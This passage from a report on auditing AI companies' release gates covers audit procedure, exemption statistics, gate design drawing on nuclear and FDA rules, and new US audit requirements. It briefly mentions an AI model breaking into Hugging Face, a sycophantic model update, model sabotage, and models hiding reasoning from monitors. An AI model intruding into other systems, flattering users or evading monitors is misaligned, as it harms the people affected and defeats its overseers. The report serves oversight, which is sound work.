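On August 18, 2026, eleven days after finding that it could not rule out a Critical rating for Astra, OpenAI announced that it would rewrite the Preparedness Framework. According to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026), models were approaching or reaching thresholds in the framework, which mostly dated from 2023. OpenAI described the new safety measures as part of a broader tightening, not simply a reaction to the break-in.

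OpenAI rated Astra and launched it in September under the existing April 2025 version of its Preparedness Framework, although starting to rewrite a rule just as it begins to bind invites suspicion. On September 28, OpenAI wrote in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (2026) that it was still "working on a framework to codify these practices", which included structured safety documentation before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues. Its safety newsroom listed no new Preparedness Framework among the posts from October 7 to November 9. On November 18 it published *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), which describes its safeguards from training to release but does not replace the framework.

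It is therefore too early to judge whether the rewrite makes the rules stricter. The practices OpenAI has announced since July, such as wider monitoring and stronger isolation of risky work, are mostly stricter than before. But a company can add safeguards and remove a limit in the same revision, as Anthropic did when it introduced Risk Reports and dropped the pause. The first passage to compare will be OpenAI's commitment to halt development at the Critical level. If the rewrite removes that commitment or lets leadership set it aside more easily, the next step is to apply the old wording to the model OpenAI is then training.

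## Auditing a past launch step by step

An auditor with access to a company's records can apply all the earlier questions to a single launch. The auditor may be an employee, an outside assessor or an investigator working for the board. Most of the work is putting events in order. It helps that the launch is over, because staff made most of the records before they knew anyone would examine them.

### List what people could use

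The auditor starts by listing every version of the product that anyone could use, using access logs rather than the launch calendar, which contains only what the company chose to call a launch. Microsoft's calendar for the new Bing might have started in February 2023, but its server logs would have recorded people in India using the chatbot before then.

One product name can cover several models, so the auditor needs the identifier of the exact model that answered each request. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) suggests taking a statistical signature of a model's behavior to confirm that the company deployed the same model the auditors examined.

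Access logs can be incomplete. Computing records are a useful cross-check because running a large model always uses a lot of chips. If these records show a weekend of heavy use that no access log accounts for, some use went unlogged.

### Put the events in order

For each version, the auditor then dates six kinds of event.

| Event | Where to find the date | What can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| First internal use for real work | Access logs, code repositories | Early testing can look like work |
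| First use by an outsider | Access logs, billing records, contracts | A partner may have had access before the public |
| Choice of class | The review ticket and its edit history | Someone may have changed the class later |
| Each required test | Result files that identify the model | Testers may have used an earlier version |
| Launch decision | Minutes, approval emails | Staff may have filed the form days afterward |
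| Any change to the gate's rules | Saved versions of the policy | A new interpretation can have the same effect as an amendment |

Before looking at the dates, the auditor should write down the order of steps the gate required, using the text in force at the time, because the same sequence can break one company's rules and satisfy another's. For example, one company told the Future of Life Institute that outside tests finished only after broad internal use. That would breach a gate that required the tests before internal use, but not one that required them only before public release.

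An auditor sometimes needs the hour of each event as well as the date. Anthropic's staff reportedly began using Claude Mythos on the day the company's new safety policy took effect, so the date alone would not be enough to tell which policy applied.

*Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (Homewood, Williams and colleagues, 2025) sorts evidence into four kinds. Structural evidence, such as organization charts and board minutes, shows how a company intends to govern itself. Procedural evidence includes process documents, request tickets and approval emails. Operational evidence comes from interviews, message threads and watching people work. Technical evidence comes from system logs and test results. An auditor who has only structural evidence may be unable to tell whether anyone follows the company's policy. It is sensible to confirm each important date with two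 kinds of evidence, such as an approval email and a server log.

### Collect the exemptions and find the objectors

The auditor should collect every exemption from at least the past year. A single exemption often looks reasonable until the auditor sees that the same manager granted nine others with the same one-sentence explanation. The auditor should also list releases with neither a review nor an exemption, because perhaps nobody made a decision about them.

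The auditor can check whether the reason given for each exemption was true. If a team wrote that an update added no new capabilities, the test scores and the list of connected tools should match that claim.

People who objected to the launch can often explain what the files leave out. Their names may appear in comments on drafts, in minutes, or on tickets that someone closed without acting on them. The auditor should ask what they thought was missing, whom they told and what answer they got. Objectors can be wrong, so a careful written answer to an objection is good evidence of a real review, even if the launch went ahead.

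Some staff will hold back information. Homewood and colleagues warn that employees may fear retaliation, doubt that speaking up will change anything, or worry about breaching a confidentiality agreement. They may also stand to gain financially from the launch. The paper recommends private interviews and clear instructions from managers about what staff may share. An auditor can further protect objectors by also interviewing people who supported the launch, so that being interviewed does not identify anyone as a critic.

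### Write down the innocent explanation

Few projects follow the required order perfectly. Before judging an anomaly, the auditor should write down the most plausible innocent explanation for it and the record that should exist if that explanation is true.

If the approval form is dated three days after the release, the decision-maker may have approved the launch in a meeting and filed the form later. In that case, there should be minutes or a message from before the release. If the released model differs from the one the testers had, engineers may have only corrected a display error. The change log should then show that they did not change the weights, filters or tools. If a planned test is missing, a better one may have replaced it, and the replacement should appear in a plan that predates the results.

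A missing record makes the innocent explanation less likely but doesn't disprove it, since people do approve things in conversation without writing it down. The company should also get a chance to respond. Brundage and colleagues recommend letting companies correct factual errors but not influence the conclusions.

### An invented example with 40 releases

In this invented example, a company made 40 releases in a year, reviewed 26 and exempted the other 14. Its auditor suspects that teams seek exemptions when quarterly targets are due, so the auditor compares exemptions in the last two weeks of each quarter with those in the rest of the year.

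| | Last two weeks of a quarter | Rest of the quarter | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exempted | 11 | 3 | 14 |
| Reviewed | 6 | 20 | 26 |
| Total | 17 | 23 | 40 |

The last two weeks of a quarter accounted for 79% of the exempted releases and 23% of the reviewed ones. A one-sided Fisher's exact test gives the probability of a gap at least this large, in the suspected direction, if timing and exemptions were unrelated.

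The test treats the 40 releases as a shuffled deck of cards, with the 17 late ones marked, and deals 14 cards to stand for the exemptions. On average, about six of the 14 would be late. There are 23,206,929,840 possible hands of 14 cards. The number with exactly 11 late ones is C(17, 11) × C(23, 3), where C(*n*, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* cards from *n*. This equals 12,376 × 1,771, or 21,917,896. Adding the hands with 12, 13 or 14 late cards gives 23,538,880. Dividing this by the number of possible hands gives 0.00101, so a random deal would include at least 11 late releases about once in a thousand times.

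The one-in-a-thousand result means that timing and exemptions are probably related, but the relation may be harmless. Teams may save small fixes for the end of the quarter, and small fixes may deserve exemptions whenever they come. One in a thousand is therefore not the chance that the company is innocent.

The totals in the first table fit two very different explanations. Suppose, for example, that 18 of the 40 releases were small updates and that all 14 exemptions went to them.

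| | Small updates in the last two weeks | Small updates at other times |
|---|---|---|
| Story A | 11 of 14 exempted (79%) | 3 of 4 exempted (75%) |
| Story B | 11 of 11 exempted (100%) | 3 of 7 exempted (43%) |

In story A, the company treated small updates almost the same all year but released more of them at the end of each quarter. In story B, it never reviewed small updates at the end of a quarter but usually reviewed them at other times. The same test, applied only to the small updates in story B, gives a probability of about 1 in 87. This is weaker evidence than before, but size no longer explains the gap.

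The comparison is useless if the launch teams decided which updates were small. Someone who doesn't know the release dates or which releases were exempt should use the change logs to sort the updates by size. The test also treats the 14 exemptions as separate decisions, so it overstates the evidence if one decision covered five related updates. An auditor who tries many time windows will eventually find a striking gap by chance, which is why the two-week window had to be chosen before making the comparison.

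The auditor would need other records to determine whether anyone was evading review. A written rule from before the year began, applied the same way every month, would support the company. The exemption requests matter most, especially if someone wrote in one that the product would miss the quarter if it went to review. The auditor should also check how long the reviewers' queue was. If reviewers were overwhelmed at the end of each quarter, managers may have granted exemptions to clear the backlog, which is a failure of staffing as much as of honesty. The company can also review the exempted updates now to see whether an earlier review would have caught any problems.

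### What an audit may be unable to establish

A study of hiring software shows that a missing document can prove little. Since July 2023, New York City's Local Law 144 has required employers that use certain automated tools to screen job applicants or staff to get an independent bias audit every year, publish the results and notify applicants. For *Null Compliance* (2024), 155 student investigators searched for these documents from 391 employers in the autumn of 2023. They found 18 audit reports, including two that employers supplied later, and 13 notices.

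The approximately 95% of employers without a public report did not necessarily break the law. The law covers a tool only if it has enough influence on the decision, for example if the employer relies on its output alone or gives it more weight than any other factor. Two employers can therefore use identical software when only one of them is covered. Each employer decides for itself whether its tool is covered and does not have to publish that decision. An employer without a public report may have used no such tool, judged that its tool was outside the law, still been looking for an auditor, or kept an embarrassing result private.

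The study calls this "null compliance", because outsiders cannot tell whether a missing report is a violation. Of the 26 employers that answered a follow-up inquiry, 23 said the law did not apply to them. Some of the 391 employers had no open jobs in the city during the search, but even among the 267 that did, only 14 had published an audit. Gerchick et al. (2025) still found public audits for only about 2% of Fortune 500 companies as of November 2024.

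The published reports may also have been unusually favorable. Only nine of their 386 ratios comparing how the tools treated different groups were below 0.8, a level US regulators use as a rough warning sign of discrimination. In a companion study, several auditors said clients had paid for an audit and then declined to post it.

An auditor inside a company can do better than the students by asking for the record of the decision that a gate did not apply. But if a release has neither a review nor a note explaining why it didn't need one, the auditor may be no better placed than an outsider.

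Audits also depend on the skill of the people who do them. The agency that enforces New York City's AI hiring law checked 32 published audits and found one problem. State auditors found at least 17 potential problems in the same set, according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). The state auditors also found that the agency had not used its own enforcement workbook or consulted the city's technology office. A second team should therefore recheck a sample of any audit that finds almost nothing wrong.

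How much an audit can establish also depends on its depth. Brundage and colleagues describe four levels of assurance. At the first, auditors spend a few weeks testing a model and reading documents, so they can't tell whether staff do what the documents describe. At the second, they spend months, rerun some of the company's tests, interview staff, and read release checklists, escalation logs and decision records. Auditors need at least the second level to conclude that "the release gate was followed for this deployment".

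Even at the second level, auditors assume that the company is not actively deceiving them and that the areas they sampled are typical. The two highest levels are meant to detect deliberate concealment, but according to the paper, neither was feasible as of January 2026. The procedure described here is at about the second level. It should catch carelessness and most workarounds, but a company willing to forge its logs could probably defeat it.

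### Internal audit at AI companies

Many large companies have an internal audit team, which checks whether the company's controls work and reports to the board instead of to senior managers. *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function* (Schuett, 2023) argued that AI developers should have one too, and found no sign that any did. Outside directors work part-time and depend on what executives tell them, but internal auditors could attend meetings, interview staff and read documents to find out whether a company was treating its safety framework as a formality. They could also take complaints from employees who did not trust their managers.

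Schuett acknowledged that executives often find informal ways to influence internal auditors, that few people understand both auditing and advanced AI, and that audits can delay launches. According to its advertisement for an *Operations & Compliance Audit Leader*, OpenAI has since started to build an internal audit team "from the ground up". The company listed the job under Finance, so the team may not examine safety gates as closely as spending.

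*How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (Gomez, Buick and colleagues, 2025) works through the practical choices. It discusses auditors' access using the same four kinds of evidence as Homewood and colleagues. Without interviews and incident records, auditors can judge whether a control is well designed but not whether it works. Without logs and test results, they can offer almost no assurance about a model. Because such material would also help thieves and attackers, the paper suggests showing it to auditors in secure rooms or giving them monitored access for a limited time.

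If a company still withholds something, the auditors should explain how that limits their conclusions. METR's review of a 2025 Anthropic report on sabotage by AI models is a partial precedent. METR relied mainly on Anthropic's answers about a detailed list of assumptions rather than inspecting the most sensitive evidence directly, and it identified where the support was strong or limited.

According to the paper, a chief auditor on the company's staff who can bring in outside specialists offers the most flexibility. Employees know the systems and can handle secrets safely, but outsiders may doubt their independence. An outside firm looks more independent, although it may also be selling the company other services. Engineers who move into internal audit need a waiting period before they examine controls they helped design.

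Yearly audits are the norm for high-risk areas in other industries. Gomez and colleagues cite an estimate that major AI models come out about every 110 days, so three launches could pass between audits. They would still audit governance yearly, including release gates, because decision-making structures change slowly. They would add focused six- to eight-week reviews after incidents or sudden changes. A year seems too long for some release gates, since Anthropic alone revised its safety policy five times between February and July 2026.

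Homewood and colleagues warn that staff may behave differently when they expect a review. Auditors can reduce this problem by choosing past launches at random, including some that the teams called minor.

The Future of Life Institute found in July 2026 that companies' safety frameworks sometimes lacked genuinely independent audits. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) reports that six companies have agreed to hire outside safety auditors by December 31. Those auditors, like the evaluators already working inside Anthropic and OpenAI, can follow the procedure described here only if they have access to decision records as well as models.

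### How to grade the findings

The auditor grades each launch separately, working down this list and stopping at the first grade that fits.

| Grade | What the auditor has to find |
|---|---|
| Gate held | The right person or body decided after the required tests and before the use that the gate covers |
| Valid exemption | Someone entitled to do so waived the check in advance, for a recorded reason that was true |
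| Purpose met by other means | Nobody waived the check properly, but other work answered the same safety question in time |
| Workaround | The wording arguably allowed the launch, but nobody made the check the gate exists to secure |
| Violation | The wording did not allow the launch |

A forged approval or test result makes the launch a violation, even if other work met the review's purpose. If a crucial record is missing, the auditor should withhold a grade and say which record is missing, because recording "gate held" by default would reward companies for keeping poor files. A launch that receives the third grade may still have broken the law, since a law may require the exact check that the company replaced.

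The auditor should judge whether a company followed its gate separately from whether the gate was good enough. OpenAI would probably get the top grade for following its gate when it launched the sycophantic GPT-4o update, but its launch criteria were weak. The auditor should report that weakness, and any drift, as findings about the gate.

A launch can also earn a good grade after nearly bypassing review. By Mira Murati's account, GPT-4 Turbo would have bypassed review if she had not checked a false claim about legal clearance. That claim would deserve its own finding, since the next employee who hears a similar claim might not check it.

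In the invented example, the auditor would need to grade each of the 14 exemptions separately. The statistics were a reason to open the files, but some of the 11 late exemptions could be valid, and any of the three early ones could be a workaround.

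## Designing a gate that is harder to bypass

An audit finds a workaround only after people have used the product. A company that knows the usual workarounds can design its gate to make them harder to use, or at least to leave a record of them. Every such improvement has a drawback, and most have a weakness that a determined team could exploit.

### When the gate applies

Product names make poor triggers for a review because the launch team chooses them. A model's capabilities, access to other systems and number of users are harder to relabel. A company could require a review whenever a model's scores on a fixed set of tests rise by a stated amount, whenever it gets a new tool or permission, and at every tenfold increase in users. A product that grew from 1,000 users to a billion would then face six reviews because of its growth, even if the company called it a beta throughout. Google's Deep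 Think update of February 2026 would have triggered a review because of its scores, whatever model it ran on.

METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025) works in a similar way. METR wrote it for an imaginary developer, drawing mainly on the EU's Code of Practice, and does not present it as a recommendation. The developer runs a light check each time effective compute (computing power adjusted for better algorithms) doubles, after each later stage of training, and before the model reaches new teams, gets new tools or runs significant internal operations. It does a full assessment before release and whenever the model's abilities, tendencies or access change materially. It repeats this assessment at least every six months for its most capable released models, with some exceptions.

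With capability triggers, a company has to test a model before it knows whether the gate applies. If the quick tests underestimate the model, the full review never starts. OpenAI made this kind of mistake with the model that broke into Hugging Face. Access triggers, such as a model gaining internet access, are a good backup because they don't require anyone to estimate the model's capabilities. Triggers based on user counts can miss heavy use, since one customer can run thousands of copies of an agent.

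Review should also be the default. The software that releases models could block any version without an approval or an exemption on file, so a remark that "legal says it's fine" would not be enough. Each exemption would need a written reason, an expiry date and a signature from someone outside the launch team, and the board would see a monthly count by team and by signer. The weakness is that signers may start granting exemptions out of habit. If a signer has granted 50 exemptions and refused none, probably either the trigger for review is too broad or the signer has stopped reading the requests, and a second signature would fix neither problem.

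A company needs a separate check before its staff start relying on a model. In an August 2025 version of its example, METR set conditions for using a model that could do much of a company's AI research. The company has to limit the model's opportunities for sabotage and have testers attack those limits. It also needs a safety case that both a governance board and an outside organization approve. Like Amodei's proposed waiting period, this check delays the company's own research. The test phase needs an end date because the check fails if "testing" gradually turns into ordinary work.

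### How much testing, and against what limit

A minimum testing period keeps a fixed launch date from cutting the review short, and restarting it after a material change stops a company from testing one model and releasing another. But a full restart also delays the release when the change is a repair. Eleven days after giving SecureBio the corrected version, OpenAI released GPT-6.2. Restarting a period of 20 business days would have pushed the release into December. A team facing that delay would be tempted to call the repair minor, or to leave the fault unfixed and rely on filters.

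It would be better to restart only the tests that the change could affect, and to let the reviewers choose them. This works well for a new filter but less well for retraining, which can alter abilities that nobody meant to change.

Each threshold should specify a test and the margin of error the company will accept. Under METR's August version, a model is in the cyberattack tier if it can succeed half the time on challenges that would take a typical human expert eight hours. Suppose a company has 40 such challenges and its model solves 15, or 37.5%. The method used earlier for Grok 4.1 gives a 95% interval of about 22% to 53%, so the company can't rule out that the model belongs in the tier. It could do so only if the model solved about a third of the challenges or fewer.

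A strict margin will hold back some models that are below the limit. The company also needs many difficult tasks, which are expensive to write and soon become too easy. METR's imaginary developer instead presumes that a model belongs in the biology tier if it does as well on standard tests as earlier models that their developers treated as possibly dangerous. The presumption holds until better evidence shows otherwise. OpenAI could not have assumed that GPT-5.3-Codex lacked autonomy if its framework had contained a similar presumption about autonomy.

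### Who can change the rule, and who applies it

A company could let stricter rules take effect at once but hold back looser ones until after the next launch. Anthropic narrowed its standard on insider theft eight days before releasing Claude Opus 4. Under this rule, it would have had to meet the older standard before the release. A team could get around the delay by launching something trivial first, so the rule also needs a minimum wait, perhaps 90 days. The delay also has to apply to changes to the delay rule itself, or leaders could repeal it first.

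The drawback is that a bad rule stays in force for one more launch. Karnofsky's warning applies here, because staff who are stuck with a rule they can't meet may distort the assessment. A one-time exemption that the board signs and publishes before the launch would be better than a quiet amendment.

A reviewer's pay and promotion should not depend on shipping, but that is difficult to arrange inside an AI company. Many employees own shares, so a delayed launch could cost a reviewer money even if a board committee sets salaries and no manager intervenes. Paying reviewers mostly in cash would help, but it would make the job harder to fill. Reviewers also need a way to be promoted without returning to the product teams. Otherwise they may hesitate to block a launch by a future boss. The aviation reforms, which left Boeing's representatives on the company's payroll, did not remove that kind of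 pressure.

### How nuclear plants screen changes

Nuclear plants have dealt with frequent changes for decades. A US rule from 1962, 10 CFR 50.59, lets a plant make some changes without first asking the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC). The rule starts from the plant's safety analysis report, which describes the plant, the accidents it has to withstand and the calculations showing that it can.

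The current text is in eCFR's *Changes, tests, and experiments*, part of the online edition of federal regulations. It works in four steps:

1. Staff decide whether a proposal is a change, meaning that it affects what the equipment is designed to do, how the plant performs or controls that function, or an evaluation showing that it will work.
2. If the proposal would alter the technical specifications in the plant's license, the NRC has to approve it first.
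3. Otherwise, staff answer eight questions. A single yes means that the plant needs a license amendment before it makes the change.
4. If every answer is no, the plant may go ahead. It has to keep a written evaluation giving its reasons and send the NRC a summary at least every 24 months.

The right-hand column below is an adaptation for AI models.

| Would the change... | A version for an AI model |
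|---|---|
| make a known type of accident more than minimally more frequent? | Will more people try a known kind of misuse, or succeed at it? |
| make safety equipment more than minimally more likely to malfunction? | Will a filter or monitor fail more often? |
| make a known accident more than minimally worse? | Could a successful misuse do more harm, for example through a new tool? |
| make an equipment malfunction more than minimally worse? | Will more harm follow if a filter or monitor fails? |
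| make a different type of accident possible? | Can the model cause a kind of harm that nobody assessed? |
| make a malfunction with a different result possible? | Can a safeguard fail in a new way, for example because the model hides its reasoning? |
| exceed or alter a design limit for a barrier that contains radioactive material? | Does the change exceed or move a safety limit? |
| depart from the evaluation method used in the safety analysis? | Has the company changed the test or how it scores the results? |

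The sixth question would have caught MCAS, which gave an old sensor fault a new and far more dangerous result. Under the nuclear rule, a plant's procedures also include the response times it assumes for its operators, so a change that undermined those assumptions would need an evaluation. Boeing, by contrast, kept relying on a four-second response after expanding MCAS. The eighth question would have applied when xAI switched to a modified version of its honesty test.

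The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Changes, Tests, and Experiments* (1999) overhauled the rule for which changes to a nuclear facility need the agency's approval. Before then, a change needed approval if it raised an "unreviewed safety question". The NRC dropped the term because people confused whether a change was safe with whether the NRC had to review it. AI companies could use the same distinction. An engineer who is sure that an update is harmless may be right to expect it to pass review, but that confidence doesn't justify skipping the review.

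The NRC also separated installing equipment from using it. A plant operator may install and test a modification before the agency approves its use, provided the installation and tests don't need approval. The operator takes the risk that the NRC will refuse. An AI company could adopt this rule almost unchanged by letting a small team test a model in isolation while everyone else waits for approval.

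The old rule required approval if the probability of an accident "may be increased" at all. The new one requires it only if the increase is more than minimal, which is more workable but gives staff more to argue about. Staff also compare each change with the plant's current state, which includes earlier changes, so minimal increases could add up, as small steps can in a gradual rollout.

Plant owners and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission disagreed about what counts as a change. Owners wanted to screen out trivial additions and evaluate related changes together. Evaluating changes together makes sense when one can't work without another, but an improvement in one place could then hide a new danger elsewhere. In later guidance, the commission limited what a plant could call maintenance, so plants couldn't use that label to skip evaluating a new fuel design or extra equipment on a safety power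 supply.

A written procedure also fails when nobody notices that practice has changed. During refueling, Millstone Unit 1 in Connecticut routinely moved all its fuel into a storage pool, although its safety documents treated this as an unusual event. George Galatis, an engineer at the utility, objected for years before Time magazine put the story on its cover in March 1996. The reactor never restarted, and the case was one reason the NRC reexamined the rule. During that review, one commenter asked the NRC to apply the rule only to proposed changes and exclude "de facto" changes like Millstone's.

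The most useful practice for AI companies to copy is writing down the reason each time they decide that no approval is needed. The questions also concern consequences, so renaming a product doesn't change the answers. Other parts fit AI poorly. AI companies have no equivalent of a safety analysis report that lists the possible accidents with calculated frequencies, so they have little basis for judging what is "more than minimal". A plant can often show that a new pump affects only one system, while retraining can alter the whole model. A summary every two years would cover dozens of model versions, so a monthly one would suit software better. The NRC can also inspect a plant's answers and suspend its license, but no US agency licenses AI models.

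### The cost of heavier gates

A stricter gate can make a product less safe if it delays repairs or if staff learn to avoid it. *Accelerate* (2018), by Nicole Forsgren, Jez Humble and Gene Kim, reported surveys of thousands of people who work on software. Teams that needed approval from a manager or an outside board released changes more slowly and took longer to recover from failures, yet their changes failed no less often. This is a correlation, and companies with unreliable systems may be more likely to create approval boards. Another limit is that the surveys measured ordinary failures, which users notice and engineers can reverse. Still, the finding is a good reason to doubt any gate where the approvers know little about the change.

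Hospitals have better evidence on workarounds. Many require nurses to scan a patient's wristband and the medicine before giving a dose. Ross Koppel and colleagues (2008) found 15 kinds of workaround, such as scanning a spare copy of the wristband away from the patient, and traced them to 31 causes, including torn labels and dead batteries. Nurses overrode the system's alerts for about 10% of the medicines they recorded. But when Eric Poon and colleagues (2010) observed about 14,000 doses at a Boston hospital, the rate of errors other than wrong timing was 11.5% without scanning and 6.8% with it. A gate can therefore be worth having even if people sometimes bypass it, and fixing the problems that lead them to do so may do more good than punishing them.

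There is also evidence that strict gates push activity to where they don't apply. Under the US Clean Air Act, new power plants and those undergoing major modifications needed modern pollution controls, but existing plants could often run without them. This gave utilities a reason to keep old plants going and to describe large upgrades as routine maintenance. In 1999, the federal government sued seven utilities over such work. The utilities replied that they had followed the usual understanding of "routine", though several later settled and agreed to install expensive controls.

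AI companies could respond the same way. A strict gate on public release makes internal use more attractive, and a strict gate on new models encourages a company to keep updating an old one. The gate should also cover internal use and updates to existing models, even if each review has to be lighter.

### Light reviews for small changes

Matching the review to the change can limit the burden of reviews. In the tiered gate below, anyone unsure which tier applies picks the heavier one.

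| Tier | Changes that belong in it | Check | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Light | All eight answers are no | Automated tests, on the same day | The release software, while reviewers recheck a random sample |
| Middle | A new group of users, or a tool that can do little harm | Targeted tests over several days | One independent reviewer |
| Full | A new model, a new kind of harm, weaker safeguards or access to critical systems | The complete evaluation | The company's review body |

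Tiers bring back the risk of misclassification, as US regulation of medical devices shows. High-risk devices need full approval from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), but a maker can often use a lighter route called 510(k) by showing that its device is substantially equivalent to one already on the market. In a 1996 case, the Supreme Court cited an average of 1,200 hours for a full review and 20 for a 510(k) review.

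The DePuy ASR XL, a metal hip implant, reached the market through the lighter 510(k) route. DePuy recalled its ASR implants in 2010, after about 93,000 patients worldwide had received one and many had needed further surgery. Brent Ardaugh and colleagues (2013) traced the chain of equivalence claims behind the implant through 95 earlier devices and more than five decades. In 2011, the Institute of Medicine, an advisory body, had recommended replacing the 510(k) route because a device's resemblance to an older one does not show that either is safe. The FDA kept the route, and most devices that use it cause no scandal, but few software companies would want to defend skipping full review for 95 "minor" updates in a row.

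Random checks make it riskier for a team to deliberately misclassify a change. Suppose a company puts 200 changes in the light tier each quarter, five of them wrongly, and reviewers recheck 20 at random. The reviewers have about a 41% chance of finding at least one of the five in a quarter, and about an 88% chance over four such quarters. That will deter a team that expects to still be at the company next year, but a recheck may come too late to stop a dangerous release. Changes that give a model new access should therefore never qualify for the light tier.

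### The White House accord and the Illinois audits

Two outside checks could soon test whether companies' gates work. On September 29, 2026, leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed an accord with President Trump. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes its four layers: controls that monitor models during training and deployment, an internal team that checks those controls, an independent outside auditor or evaluator, and a committee of independent directors that receives the reports and makes sure the company fixes problems. The accord is voluntary, though Trump called it morally binding.

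According to a White House statement quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, the companies agreed to hire the auditors by December 31, committed to having minimum internal standards for their controls by January 31, 2027, and "will aim" to hold a board committee meeting by that same January date. The auditors may therefore start work a month before there is a finished standard to audit against, and Stan notes that they have no deadline for finishing.

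The accord's reported terms apply well to the Hugging Face break-in. Its controls are supposed to keep models from getting into other systems, and its internal team has to check that the company deals with detected problems. A competent team with those duties should have asked why OpenAI's tests continued after the June 27 alert. The terms have much less to do with whether a launch went through its proper review.

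The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* requires large frontier developers to publish a safety framework and comply with it from January 1, 2028, and to hire an independent auditor every year to check their compliance. The auditor gets access to unredacted documents, though the developer may require that they be read under supervision at its offices. In the audit report, the auditor must explain any material departure from the requirements and assess whether senior staff have the power to enforce them. The developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report within 30 days.

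*Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) reports penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. It describes the audit as covering the developer's duties under the whole act, but the act's text limits the audit to the section on frameworks. The duty to report serious incidents within 72 hours is in another section, so the required audit would not test it.

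| Workaround | Accord's auditors | Illinois auditors |
|---|---|---|
| Calling a launch a preview | Only if the company's controls cover previews | Uncertain, because access mainly for "researching" a model is not deployment |
| Internal use before review | Possibly, since the controls also apply during training | Yes, if the use is "extensive", which the act does not define |
| Rushed testing | Only if the new standards set a minimum | Only if the company's own framework sets one |
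| A convenient reading of a threshold | Unlikely | Yes, if the threshold is in the framework that the company published under the act |
| Loosening a rule before a launch | Unlikely | They would see the change, but the act allows it if the company publishes a reason within 30 days |

Illinois's exception for research is slightly broader than California's, which mentions only developing and evaluating a model, and it could plausibly cover a release labeled a "research preview". Illinois also copied California's computing threshold, so its auditors have no duty to examine the Claude models below it.

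The industry's main complaint is that nobody knows how to do these audits. NetChoice's *Testimony in Opposition to Illinois SB 315* (2026) objected that frontier model safety audits had no recognized standards, certified auditors or established methods. NetChoice is a trade group whose members include Google and Meta, but its objection is reasonable, since the act relies on "generally accepted auditing standards" that do not yet exist for this purpose. The objection applies more to judging whether a model is safe than to checking whether a company followed its own framework, which mostly requires dated records and interviews. Companies also have until 2028 to prepare, and the accord's audits should give them some practice.

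A bigger weakness may be that each developer chooses and pays its own auditor. Illinois bars either party from having a financial interest in the other and forbids payments that depend on the result, but an auditor who wants to be hired again still has a reason to be lenient. Esther Duflo and colleagues (2013) tested a remedy in Gujarat, India, where industrial plants hired their own pollution auditors. For a randomly chosen group of plants, the researchers assigned the auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund and rechecked some of their readings. Those auditors were about 80% less likely to report falsely that a plant met the pollution limit, and the plants polluted less. Illinois could adopt all three measures, though random assignment would be difficult while so few firms can audit a frontier developer.
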